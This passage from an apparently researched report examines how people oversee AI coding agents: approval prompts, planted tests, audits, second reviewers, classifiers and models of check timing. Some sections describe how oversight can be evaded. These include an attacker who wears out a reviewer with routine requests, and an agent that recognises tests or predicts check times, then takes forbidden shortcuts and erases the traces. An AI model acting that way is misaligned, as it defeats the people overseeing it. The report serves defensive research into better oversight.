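Shifts also work better for screening baggage than they would for supervising agents. A screener can judge the next bag without knowing anything about the last one, so a colleague can take over in seconds. Someone who takes over an agent session has to learn what the agent has done and why. If two developers swapped every 20 minutes during a three-hour session, they would make eight handovers. If catching up took ten minutes each time, it would take up 80 minutes of the session.

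A break creates a smaller version of the same problem if the agent keeps working, because the developer comes back rested but has missed part of the job. Pausing the agent during the break avoids this, and the only drawback is the lost time. For long sessions, it would make sense to put breaks and handovers at the end of a stage, when there is less unfinished work to explain, though none of these trials tested that.

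### Approvals in current products

Claude Code combines several of these ideas. The developer can approve a plan first. Auto mode then blocks many irreversible actions and lets most others run. The developer can also set "ask" rules, which force a prompt before specific commands.

Anthropic's documentation describes limits on how far one approval extends. If the classifier blocks an action, the developer can permit it in conversation, but the message has to name the specific danger. "You can force-push" is too vague because it doesn't name the branch whose shared history the agent would overwrite. The permission normally covers one action unless the developer makes it standing. These limits are a sensible protection against approving everything at once, and they require the developer to know what they are permitting.

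The ordinary prompt for a shell command also makes it easy to stop answering requests. When auto mode is available, the prompt includes an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. Developers can therefore end most prompts just when they are tired of them and least inclined to read one. Prompts that come from an "ask" rule don't offer this option, because auto mode would still show them.

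The return to manual approval after repeated blocks is also brief, because auto mode resumes once the developer approves the prompted action. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the developer's systems. Most of these prompts may therefore concern harmless actions, and a developer who learns this will expect the next one to be harmless too. In automated runs with nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with other work.

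OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with consequences outside the browser and required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email. A user who has to watch is in the same position as the driver of a car with Level 2 automation, who has to notice problems without a prompt.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a broader set of measures for agents. Developers would define in advance what an agent may do without approval, and the agent would finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review. Before a consequential step, the overseer would have to verify something explicitly or choose between options. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks with and without AI, and divide long or high-stakes jobs among several people. Breaks and rotations don't rely on people noticing their own fatigue.

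Their position paper draws on research in other fields and reports no trial of all the measures together. The table gives the closest test on people for each measure.

| Measure | Who uses or proposes it | Closest test on people |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan first | Claude Code | With agents: people fixed more flaws but judged no better when to trust the agent |
| Ask only about risky steps | Claude Code; Mitchell and colleagues | With a simulated agent: fewer requests, no better decisions |
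| Return to manual approval after repeated blocks | Claude Code | Anthropic's 1,053-tester experiment, which covered ordinary prompts only |
| Review a finished unit of work | Mitchell and colleagues | With a coding agent: people fixed 39% of silent defects |
| Record the overseer's view before the agent's | Mitchell and colleagues | With an agent, but not randomised: analysts who had taken a side still often switched |
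| Breaks and shifts | Mitchell and colleagues | Laboratory watch-keeping and baggage screening |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. This could matter a lot in practice, since most Claude Code users have turned off some prompts at some point. An employer can enforce pauses that staff would rather skip, but a developer working alone can change the setting.

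## Trials of planted tests, random audits and second reviewers

An employer that changes how an agent asks for approval still needs to check whether overseers catch harmful actions, but real harmful actions may be too rare to measure this. The employer can plant known bad actions among the agent's real ones, have someone re-examine a sample of decisions, or add a second reviewer. Most of what researchers know about planted tests comes from baggage screening and laboratory search tasks.

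### False threats in X-ray images

Airports use software called threat image projection to add a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the threat learns at once that it was a test. The software records hits and misses. At many airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

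Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. They probably catch fewer real ones, because some projected threats look wrong. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, about a third came out as unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay where no attacker would leave it, such as on top of a small purse. This happened with 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in trays but only 8% of those projected into bags. A screener can catch such a threat by noticing that the image is odd, but that doesn't help them find a real gun.

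The scores still seem useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more projected threats also do better on a certification test. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results before judging anyone, and using a large library of representative threat images. Pooled results can also reveal changes too small to notice in one person. According to CASRA (2018), an aviation security research group, the decline that Meuter and Lacherez found in busy screeners began with a drop of only 2% in the hit rate and sped up as the shift went on.

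There is less evidence that projected threats help screeners find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that didn't. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified. *Test and Evaluation Plan* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a laboratory comparison of real and projected threats for the US Federal Aviation Administration but reports no results.

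### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them answer more slowly, having them search in pairs, and mixing rare targets with common ones. According to Peltier and Becker, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of displays in which targets were common and people got feedback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports a second, partial success. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a frequent water bottle didn't help them find a rare gun.

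In the burst experiment, people searched 1,000 simulated X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. These searches were interspersed with ten bursts of 40 images, in which half the images contained a target and people learned after each answer whether they were right. With the bursts, people missed rare targets no more often than common ones. But they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. The bursts apparently loosened their criterion for reporting a target.

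The remedy also took a lot of extra work, because the bursts added 400 images to the original 1,000. They raised the share of images with a target from 2% to about 16%. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so the effect of a short exercise at the start of the day probably wouldn't last.

Later results with trained workers were more encouraging. Bursts made cervical smear specialists and airport screeners more willing to report a target, but also improved their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe suspect that the material explains the difference, because bursts can restore sensitivity only where the rarity of targets has reduced it.

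### Planted targets or a second reader

Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists examine each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. The researchers imitated this arrangement with ordinary adults and simplified images, 4% of which contained a target. They compared it with having only one person examine each image and using the time saved for extra images, known as catch trials, which always contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and got feedback only on them.

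In the second, more realistic experiment, people working with catch trials found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity was about the same as with two readers, so Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

The result doesn't rule out a benefit from catch trials, because they were compared with a second reader, not with a single reader working without help. The experiment also had only seven pairs of readers, so it could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction. Each person saw a similar number of images, but the workloads may still have differed, because people in the first experiment took 22.8 seconds to answer "absent" with catch trials and 13.5 seconds without them.

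Becker and colleagues compared planted targets with no help. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L-shaped distractors in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. The students did this once without feedback and once with 50 extra displays that gave feedback. For some students, the extra displays came in a burst in the middle of the task, and half contained a T. For the others, the extra displays appeared at random throughout the task, and all contained a T (“probe trials”). Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts when they had the extra displays, and the scattered displays helped about as much as the burst. False alarms stayed at about 2% or below.

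In their next experiment, people had to look for both a T and an O, but the probes contained only one of these letters, and people got no better at finding the other. In a third experiment, detection rose from 68% to 76% with probes, although eye tracking showed that people didn't inspect more of each display. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes. Frequent probes seem to have taught people what to look for, with little sign that people searched more thoroughly in general.

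| Experiment | Added items, as a share of all | Compared with | Real targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, bursts | 29% | No bursts | More | More |
| Chen and Howe, second experiment | 42% | Two readers, with a third for disagreements | More | More |
| Becker and colleagues, scattered probes | 17% | No probes | More | About the same |

The difference in false alarms probably comes from the tasks. A T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, so Becker and colleagues' experiment produced few false alarms, with or without probes. In Chen and Howe's second experiment, targets were faint discs with fuzzy edges and harmless items were faint discs with clear edges, so a person who became more willing to report targets would also report some harmless items. Approval requests are probably more like the discs, since a harmful upload may differ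 from a harmless one only in its destination. Frequent planted tests would therefore probably make overseers refuse more harmless requests as well.

### Feedback on some answers but not all

Becker and colleagues then tested whether probes work without feedback, and people still found more of the letter that appeared in most of the probes. People who got feedback found more targets overall (75% compared with 68%), but this difference was not significantly larger when probes were present than when they were absent, so some of it may have come from chance differences between the groups. The researchers still recommend feedback because people without it overlook about 30% of planted targets, and a target they never notice can't change how many they expect.

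Feedback after every answer may do harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, and this effect was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every display. Most of that feedback would have confirmed that "absent" was correct, which could strengthen the expectation that nothing is there. The experiments also differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

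Even without planted tests, a developer learns that approving commands is usually safe, because nearly every approved command works and causes no trouble. An occasional planted test followed by an explanation would counter that lesson, while a message confirming each safe approval would reinforce it.

False feedback can make people more likely to report a target. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment in which researchers told people they had missed a target in 20% of the displays they had correctly called empty. People then found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports a benefit. But if an employer invented mistakes, developers would have good reason to distrust even its accurate feedback.

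### Measuring attention and raising it

Planted tests that measure attention should disturb ordinary behaviour as little as possible. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers came close by altering one request per person. Tests meant to raise attention have to be frequent enough to change what people expect, as they were in the experiments with bursts and probes.

The two aims conflict. Suppose one in every six requests is a test planted by the employer, and the overseer catches 80% of the tests. That rate applies to someone who expects trouble several times a day, and the same person may catch far fewer harmful actions in a month without tests. Airports avoid this problem by running tests all the time, so that screeners always work under the conditions in which the airport measures them. The score can still be too high if the tests are easy to recognise.

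Planted tests also let an employer reward overseers for catching harmful actions. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people missed fewer rare targets when finding them earned more than finding common ones, though rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. An employer can hardly base bonuses on catching real harmful actions if an overseer sees one a year, but it could base them on catching planted ones. It would also have to count needless refusals against the overseer, because otherwise the easiest way to earn the bonus would be to refuse anything unusual.

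### Random audits

In a random audit, someone re-examines a sample of an overseer's past decisions. The sample contains real actions, so the auditor can find kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant. But an audit reveals little about the catch rate when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an overseer answers 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and stops five of those. If an auditor re-examines 100 of the approved actions, the sample has about a 41% chance of including any of the five misses, so the auditor would probably find none, even though the overseer missed half of the harmful actions.

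Audits might help anyway if people work more carefully when they expect one. The closest evidence is an experiment cited by Becker and colleagues, in which a researcher filmed people searching for targets. The people being filmed found more targets overall, but rarity still reduced detection by just as much. Being filmed is different from knowing that someone will recheck the answers, but the result suggests that observation can increase effort without reducing the effect of rarity.

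Tax audits are an uncertain guide to how random audits would affect people who oversee AI agents. The prospect of an audit can change what taxpayers report because those who hide income usually know they are doing it. It may also make overseers read more carefully, but those who miss a dangerous command usually believe it is safe, and the prospect of an audit can't give them knowledge they lack.

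To measure an overseer's accuracy, an auditor has to judge the action again, preferably before seeing what the overseer decided. An overseer who expects the auditor to look for a written reason and an opened file will supply both. Most participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment would have passed an audit of whether they had checked their work, though they missed most of the silent defects.

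Supervisors also have to carry out the audits. Uber's supervisors rarely watched the recordings of test drivers, and drivers who learn this have little reason to change their behaviour.

### Two people checking the same thing

If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, only 9% will get past both. But people tend to miss the same things. Chen and Howe report that in the 2007 experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other usually missed it too. Hadjipanayi and colleagues, however, cite a laboratory version of mammogram reading in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets than people working alone. Becker and colleagues consider the evidence on double reading inconclusive and note that the practice may cost too much to use widely.

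Giving the two reviewers different jobs may work better. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite an experiment in which each person looked for a different type of target, and together they missed significantly fewer rare targets than people who had to look for every type. With agents, one reviewer might look only for data leaving the company and the other only for destructive commands. Each would have less to keep in mind, but neither would be responsible for other kinds of harmful action.

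Reviewers may also relax when they know that someone else will check. Two reviewers missing the same target doesn't prove this, because some targets are hard for everyone to spot. The driving studies provide indirect support, since many of the drivers who hit an obstacle they could see had expected the car to brake. A researcher could test this directly by telling a random half of the people reviewing an agent's commands that a colleague would check their decisions, then comparing how many planted commands each half refused.

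Adding a second reviewer would lose most of its benefit if each reviewer became even moderately less careful because of the other. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of harmful actions would together catch 91% if their misses were unrelated. If each caught only 50% because of the other, they would together catch 75%, slightly more than the 70% that one careful reviewer would catch alone.

### A classifier as the second reviewer

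Software doesn't get bored as human reviewers do, but how much it catches depends heavily on the test. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left a task's scope or risk unclear, and the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. They say the results don't contradict each other, because their requests differ fundamentally from the cases behind Anthropic's published figures. They published the test in April, before Anthropic made some of its improvements, so the current version may do better.

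Anthropic reported at the time that the classifier missed 17% of harmful actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the 17% came from a selected set of 52 actions, or about nine misses. Even if those actions were typical, the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from roughly 9% to 30%.

Anthropic later ran something like a planted-test programme for the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some attacks secret from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These results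 show that the classifier had learned more than how to recognise the examples Anthropic had seen.

A second reviewer also adds little when the first defence already stops almost every attack. In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through malicious instructions succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with the extra safeguards off, so the classifier had very few attacks left to stop.

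Developers may be able to contribute most when a request is ambiguous, because they know what they meant. But this assumes that they notice the ambiguity when a plausible command appears, and researchers would have to give people the same requests to test whether they do.

### Planting tests for people who oversee agents

An employer could adapt these methods to approval requests, but the planted tests would need to resemble the mistakes agents really make. A command to erase an entire disk would mainly test whether people read the requests at all. Anthropic describes mistakes from its own use of Claude that would make better tests. In one case, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude needed read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. An overseer can recognise either mistake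 only by comparing the action with the task.

The planted tests should also vary, since Becker and colleagues' probes didn't help people find a target that wasn't included in the probes. Some tests should be unusual but harmless requests, so that the employer can count needless refusals.

Approving a test must never carry out the action it shows. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the displayed text. In everyday work, however, the altered text may hide a real request, and an overseer who approves it has then authorised a command they never saw. The software should therefore reveal the test immediately, then show the real request and ask again. This would also stop a conscientious developer from spending an hour investigating something the agent never tried to do.

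Planted tests are harder to use in sessions with few approvals. If a three-hour session normally contains three requests, adding one test per session would make a quarter of all requests fake. Overseers might then assume that any alarming request is a test. Testing less often would avoid this, but it would take much longer to produce a usable result.

If an overseer catches a share *p* of *n* tests, an approximate 95% interval for their true catch rate is

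*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

Someone who catches 10 of 20 planted tests has an estimated catch rate of 50%, with a margin of error of plus or minus 22 points. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, gives a range of 30% to 70%. The same score could therefore come from someone who misses most harmful actions or someone who catches more than two-thirds of them. With 50 of 100 tests caught, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%.

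At one test a week, an overseer would need nearly two years to complete 100 tests. A team of 20 could complete them in five weeks, which would give a reasonable estimate of the team's average but only five results for each person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% early in a session to 30% late in it, an employer would need about 93 tests at each stage, or about 186 in total.

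## Mathematical models of how often to check

An employer that has measured its overseers' catch rate still has to decide how often an agent should ask for approval and how long it can work between checks. Simple models can help with both decisions, but most of their inputs are guesses, so they are better for finding out which quantities matter than for setting an exact schedule.

### Attention as a limited budget

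In Turan's simulation, each approval request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. A guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically and the rest go to the reviewer, so a lower threshold means more requests. After *n* requests, the reviewer's catch rate is

catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *K*)),

where *K* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they tire. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything up to the 25th request, then gets two percentage points worse with each one. From the 65th request on, they catch only one dangerous action in five.

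A dangerous action gets through if the guard runs it without asking or if a tired reviewer approves it. With more approval requests, fewer dangerous actions get past the guard but more get past the reviewer, so the total is lowest at an intermediate number of requests. Turan ran the simulation on 125 hand-labelled actions by a coding agent.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
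|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, asking the reviewer about everything was worse than using the best setting. But capacity mattered more than the setting. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who saw everything let through fewer dangerous actions than one with a capacity of 25 at the best setting.

The best settings still send most actions to the reviewer, largely because Turan chose difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous. Nearly all actions in an ordinary session are harmless, so a good guard could remove a much larger share of the review requests.

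An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. Turan simulated an attacker who hides a malicious action behind routine ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 routine actions. When the guard sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100. This comparison assumes that both guards send the malicious action to the reviewer, but a guard that sends fewer actions is more likely to let the malicious one run without review.

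These simulations involved no human reviewers. Turan assumed the shape of the decline and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, and no group of overseers in the experiments came close to that.

The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), who trained software to decide when to pass a case to a person. Their simulated person warms up before tiring. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and then falls towards 70%. An overseer who gets three requests in a session might never finish warming up, so asking less often could also make reviews less accurate. Neither their model nor Turan's includes what a person forgets between requests. Neither lets the person recover during a session, although people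 in the laboratory did recover after a break.

A single declining curve would describe some real reviewers badly. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code changes written by agents, found that approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for changes by Copilot and 3.8 for changes by Devin. It attributes the rise more to habituation than to justified trust, because reviewers also put less effort into their comments. But among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 35% became stricter.

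*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a reviewer can be overloaded long before any failure gets through. An employer therefore can't find a reviewer's capacity by waiting for a failure.

### A worked example with measured catch rates

A simpler version of the model can start from the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Suppose the catch rate starts at 17% and falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 41 requests, which brings it to 5% at the 50th. The average over *N* requests is then

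average catch rate = 0.17 × (41 ÷ *N*) × (1 − *e*^(−*N*/41)).

The overseer's average chance of stopping a dangerous action is about 3.5% over 200 requests and 13.5% over 20. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous and scattered at random. An overseer who has to approve all 200 stops an average of 0.35 dangerous actions per session, or about one every three sessions. If a filter sends the overseer only 20 actions, including all ten dangerous ones, the overseer stops an average of 1.35.

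The filter can miss many dangerous actions and still help. It breaks even if it keeps 3.5 ÷ 13.5, or about 26%, of them. However, 20 actions picked at random would include only 10% of the dangerous ones, so the filter has to keep at least 2.6 times as many as chance would. With a worse filter, it would be safer to ask about everything, even though the overseer gets tired.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the break-even point changes a lot with the assumed decline.

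| How the catch rate changes | Average over 200 requests | Average over 20 requests | Share of dangerous actions the filter must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a factor of *e* every 20 requests | 1.7% | 10.7% | 16% |
| Falls by a factor of *e* every 41 requests | 3.5% | 13.5% | 26% |
| The same, but never below 5% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 46% |
| Falls by a factor of *e* every 100 requests | 7.3% | 15.4% | 48% |
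| Stays at 17% | 17% | 17% | 100% |

The version that stops falling at 5% is probably closer to Anthropic's data, because the 5% covers everyone who saw the dangerous command after 50 or more requests, not just at the 50th. Under that version, a filter would need to keep nearly half the dangerous actions. It would need to keep even more if part of the decline came from comparing different testers rather than from fatigue.

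The starting rate does not affect the break-even point unless there is a floor. An overseer who began at 60% and tired at the same pace would also need a filter that keeps 26%. The starting rate does determine how much protection the overseer provides, and at 17% that protection is poor even with a perfect filter.

If a filter is good enough, letting it block actions makes more sense than having it refer them to a person. Auto mode's classifier recognised 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If it had passed those commands to an overseer with an average catch rate of 13.5%, the two together would have stopped only 12% of the dangerous commands. Blocking the action and letting a person overrule the block is safer, because the action stays blocked if the person is inattentive.

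The model also assumes that people judge each request better when they get fewer of them. People in Yan's experiment didn't, though each got at most 18 requests, too few for much fatigue. That result is still a reason not to count on the whole improvement from 3.5% to 13.5%. But the model may be too pessimistic in another respect, because it leaves out the low-prevalence effect, which a good filter should reduce.

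### How long to leave between checks

When mistakes are reversible, the overseer can let the agent work between checks of its results. Checking more often takes more of the overseer's time but catches mistakes sooner.

Suppose a check costs *c* hours and takes place every *T* hours. The agent makes *r* errors an hour, and each error costs *h* hours of extra repair for every hour it goes unnoticed. On average, an error occurs halfway between two checks, so it waits *T*/2 for the next one. If each check catches it with probability *d*, it takes 1/*d* checks on average to find it, and each check after the first adds another *T* hours. The average delay is therefore *T*/2 + (1/*d* − 1)*T*, or *T*(1/*d* − 1/2), and the total cost per hour of the agent's work is

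cost = *c*/*T* + *r h T* (1/*d* − 1/2).

The first part falls as *T* gets longer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when they are equal, which gives

best *T* = √(*c* ÷ (*r h* (1/*d* − 1/2))).

If a check takes five minutes, the agent makes one error every 20 hours, and each hour an error goes unnoticed adds an hour of repairs, an overseer who catches every error should check every 1.8 hours. In a three-hour session, that is roughly one check in the middle and one at the end. An overseer who catches half the errors at each check should check every 1.05 hours. Checks and the added repairs together take 5.5 minutes per hour of the agent's work for the first overseer and 9.5 minutes for the second.

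Because of the square root, the schedule doesn't have to be exact. If the overseer who catches half the errors used the 1.8-hour interval, the time lost would rise only from 9.5 to 11 minutes per hour. This helps because few developers know how often their agent makes mistakes. An estimate of the error rate that is four times too high only halves the interval.

Under the same formula, a check that catches every error can take up to 15 minutes and still be no worse overall than a five-minute check that catches half. In these conditions, making each check slower but more thorough is often better than checking more often.

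Part of the time a check takes usually depends on how much work the agent has done since the last one. If reading time grows in proportion to that work, it adds the same amount per hour whatever the interval, so it doesn't affect the best *T*. Therefore *c* includes only the fixed part, such as the time the developer needs to remember the task.

Engineers have used the same reasoning for supercomputers, which periodically save their state so they can restart after a failure. *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* (Cavelan, Raina and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard interval between saves as √(2*µC*), where *µ* is the average time between failures and *C* is the time a save takes. This is the formula above with *d* = 1 and *h* = 1.

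Silent errors corrupt the results without stopping the computer. Nobody knows when the error occurred, so the computer has to return to the last verified state and repeat everything since then. A developer who finds a wrong result but can't tell where the error began is in a similar position. Losing all the work in an interval instead of half of it shortens the best interval between checks from 1.8 hours to 1.3.

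Cavelan and colleagues then add quick, imperfect checks between the thorough ones. Their formula implies that if a thorough check takes five minutes, a quick check that catches half the errors is worth adding at the halfway point only if it takes less than about 43 seconds. A developer might have time to look at a plot or run one test, but probably not to read a long diff.

### A trial of scheduled checks

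*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested a related model on people. The agent in the model works through a fixed number of steps, each with some chance of going wrong. The model adds up the time a person needs to check the result, find the first mistake and correct it, and the time the agent needs to redo the later steps. It then chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected total.

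Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. People preferred the checkpoints by 39 to 7, and two had no preference. Each check also took 38% less time, because there was less to look at.

Checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. These results favour checking early in a task, when a misunderstanding can still spoil most of the work.

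The simulated agent made a mistake in six of each participant's seven tasks, so problems were common in the trial. The researchers based the agent's error rates on agents that got 87.5% to 93% of steps right. Under the model, a 16-step image-editing task in which 99% of steps succeed should have a single check at the end. Current agents are much more reliable than those in the study, so their users may gain less from extra checkpoints on short tasks.

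The model also assumes that a person who checks the work will recognise an error. In a preliminary study with eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The main study measured time and doesn't show whether checkpoints help people catch errors they would otherwise have missed.

People who choose their own checking intervals may not choose the best ones. In *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), participants decided how often to pay for a new reading of a changing signal. They tended to avoid long intervals even when those were best. Complacent overseers make the opposite mistake and check too rarely, but unlike a developer, these participants had nothing else to do.

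### Reading some actions carefully or all of them quickly

Instead of approving every action, an overseer could review a random sample carefully. If the sample covers a share *f* of the actions and the overseer catches a share *d* of the dangerous ones in it, the overall catch rate is *f* × *d*. Anthropic's testers, who had to answer every request, caught 13.6%. Spot checks match that when

*f* = 0.136 ÷ *d*.

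An overseer who catches 60% of dangerous actions when reading carefully would therefore need to review only 23% of all actions. In a session of 200 actions, that is 45 careful reviews instead of 200 quick approvals. The careful reviews take less total time if each one takes less than 4.4 times as long as a quick approval. If a quick approval takes 8 seconds, as in Yan's experiment, a careful review could take up to 35 seconds.

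The 60% catch rate is an assumption. None of these experiments measured how well people do when they review a random fifth of an agent's actions, and dangerous actions are just as rare in a random sample as in the full list. If the catch rate were 30%, the overseer would have to review 45% of the actions, and if it were 13.6%, the overseer would have to review all of them.

Choosing which actions to review by risk works better than choosing them at random. Suppose the riskiest 5% of actions include half the dangerous ones, and a careful reviewer catches 60% of the dangerous actions they check. Reviewing that 5% would catch 30% of all dangerous actions, while reviewing a random 5% would catch 3% on average. But an overseer who chooses only by risk score will never see the dangerous actions the score misses, so they should still pick some actions at random.

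AI companies already review tiny samples of their own agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's reports that the company escalated 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or roughly 0.0001% of all agent activity.

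If the 50 transcripts were chosen at random, a reviewer who caught 60% of the bad ones they read would find fewer than one in every million bad transcripts. Human review can therefore help find individual problems only if the monitors put the worst cases among the 50. The selection, which other AI systems do, matters more than the careful reading.

Plans for deploying agents can be far too optimistic about human reviewers. *READY or Not* (2026) models a system that sends some of an agent's cases to human reviewers, and varies their assumed success rate from 80% to 100%. This assumption, more than the agent's ability, determined how reliable the system could be. Even the lowest rate in that range is nearly six times what Anthropic's testers achieved, although approving a command is a different job from handling a whole case.

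### Checks that the agent can predict

The interval formula assumes that errors occur without regard to the schedule. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but not if the agent behaves better when it expects a check. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models are increasingly able to recognise tests and change their behaviour during them. If the agent knew that the developer checked every two hours, it could take a forbidden shortcut just after one check and remove the traces before the next.

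The economics paper *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator who inspects a firm both to learn about its quality and to make the firm work at it. When information matters most, the regulator should inspect at regular intervals, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little. When incentives matter most, the regulator should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, so that the firm never has a safe time to relax. When both matter, the regulator should leave the firm alone for a fixed period after each inspection and then inspect at random.

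The firm in this model cares about its reputation, so the result applies only to agents that adjust to the chance of a check. Random checks also let honest mistakes last longer. With an average gap of *T* hours, an error lasts *T* hours on average before the next check, instead of *T*/2 with evenly spaced checks, because errors are more likely to fall in the long gaps. In the earlier example with a perfect overseer, random checks reduce the best average gap to 1.3 hours and raise the total loss from 5.5 to 7.7 minutes per hour.

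A compromise is to divide the session into equal blocks and check at a random moment in each. The average wait is then 7/12 of a block, only slightly more than with fixed times. The weakness is that after a check, the agent can predict that there won't be another until the next block begins.

The timing of a check matters less if it covers a complete record that the agent can't alter. A shortcut taken at 10:05 is still visible at noon, even if the agent knew when the developer would look. A secure log can therefore partly replace random timing, though the developer still has to notice the shortcut.

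### Where the models fail

The interval formula doesn't apply to irreversible harm, because finding the error sooner doesn't reduce the loss. The decision is instead whether to ask before a particular action. If a share *p* of such actions are wrong and each wrong one causes a loss of *L*, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds the cost of asking.

If one action in a hundred is wrong and an approval request takes one minute, the agent should ask an overseer who catches 60% of wrong actions whenever a mistake would waste more than about 2.8 hours. For an overseer who catches 13.6%, the threshold is about 12 hours. A low catch rate makes asking less useful, but the action is still just as dangerous, so a low rate is a reason to block the action or add another safeguard rather than let it run. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes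 actions, however accurate the agent seems.

Errors also cluster, so an agent may work for days without trouble and then make several mistakes while using an unfamiliar tool. When Zhou and colleagues made four steps in the middle of a simulated task more error-prone, their model placed more checkpoints there. Under the interval formula, a stage with four times the usual error rate should be checked twice as often. A fixed schedule based on the average error rate would have too few checks in that stage and too many elsewhere.

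Repair time may also grow faster than the delay in catching a mistake when the agent builds on that mistake. Suppose an error takes one hour to repair if caught after one hour, but nine hours if caught after three. The best interval for a perfect overseer then falls from 1.8 hours to about 1.4. Once a check finds one mistake, there is more reason to look for others immediately than to wait for the next scheduled check.

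The hardest problem is that the catch rate may itself depend on the interval. Suppose overseers would catch everything in continuous contact but forget the context between checks, so that their catch rate halves with every 1.4 hours between checks. The best interval is then just under an hour. If frequent checks instead make overseers less attentive, the best interval could be longer than the formula recommends.

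The models are not based on measured curves for either effect. Turan proposes studying real reviewers to measure how their catch rate changes with the number of requests. To measure the effect of the interval between checks, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to check an agent's work every 20 minutes, every hour or every three hours, and plant the same errors in every session.
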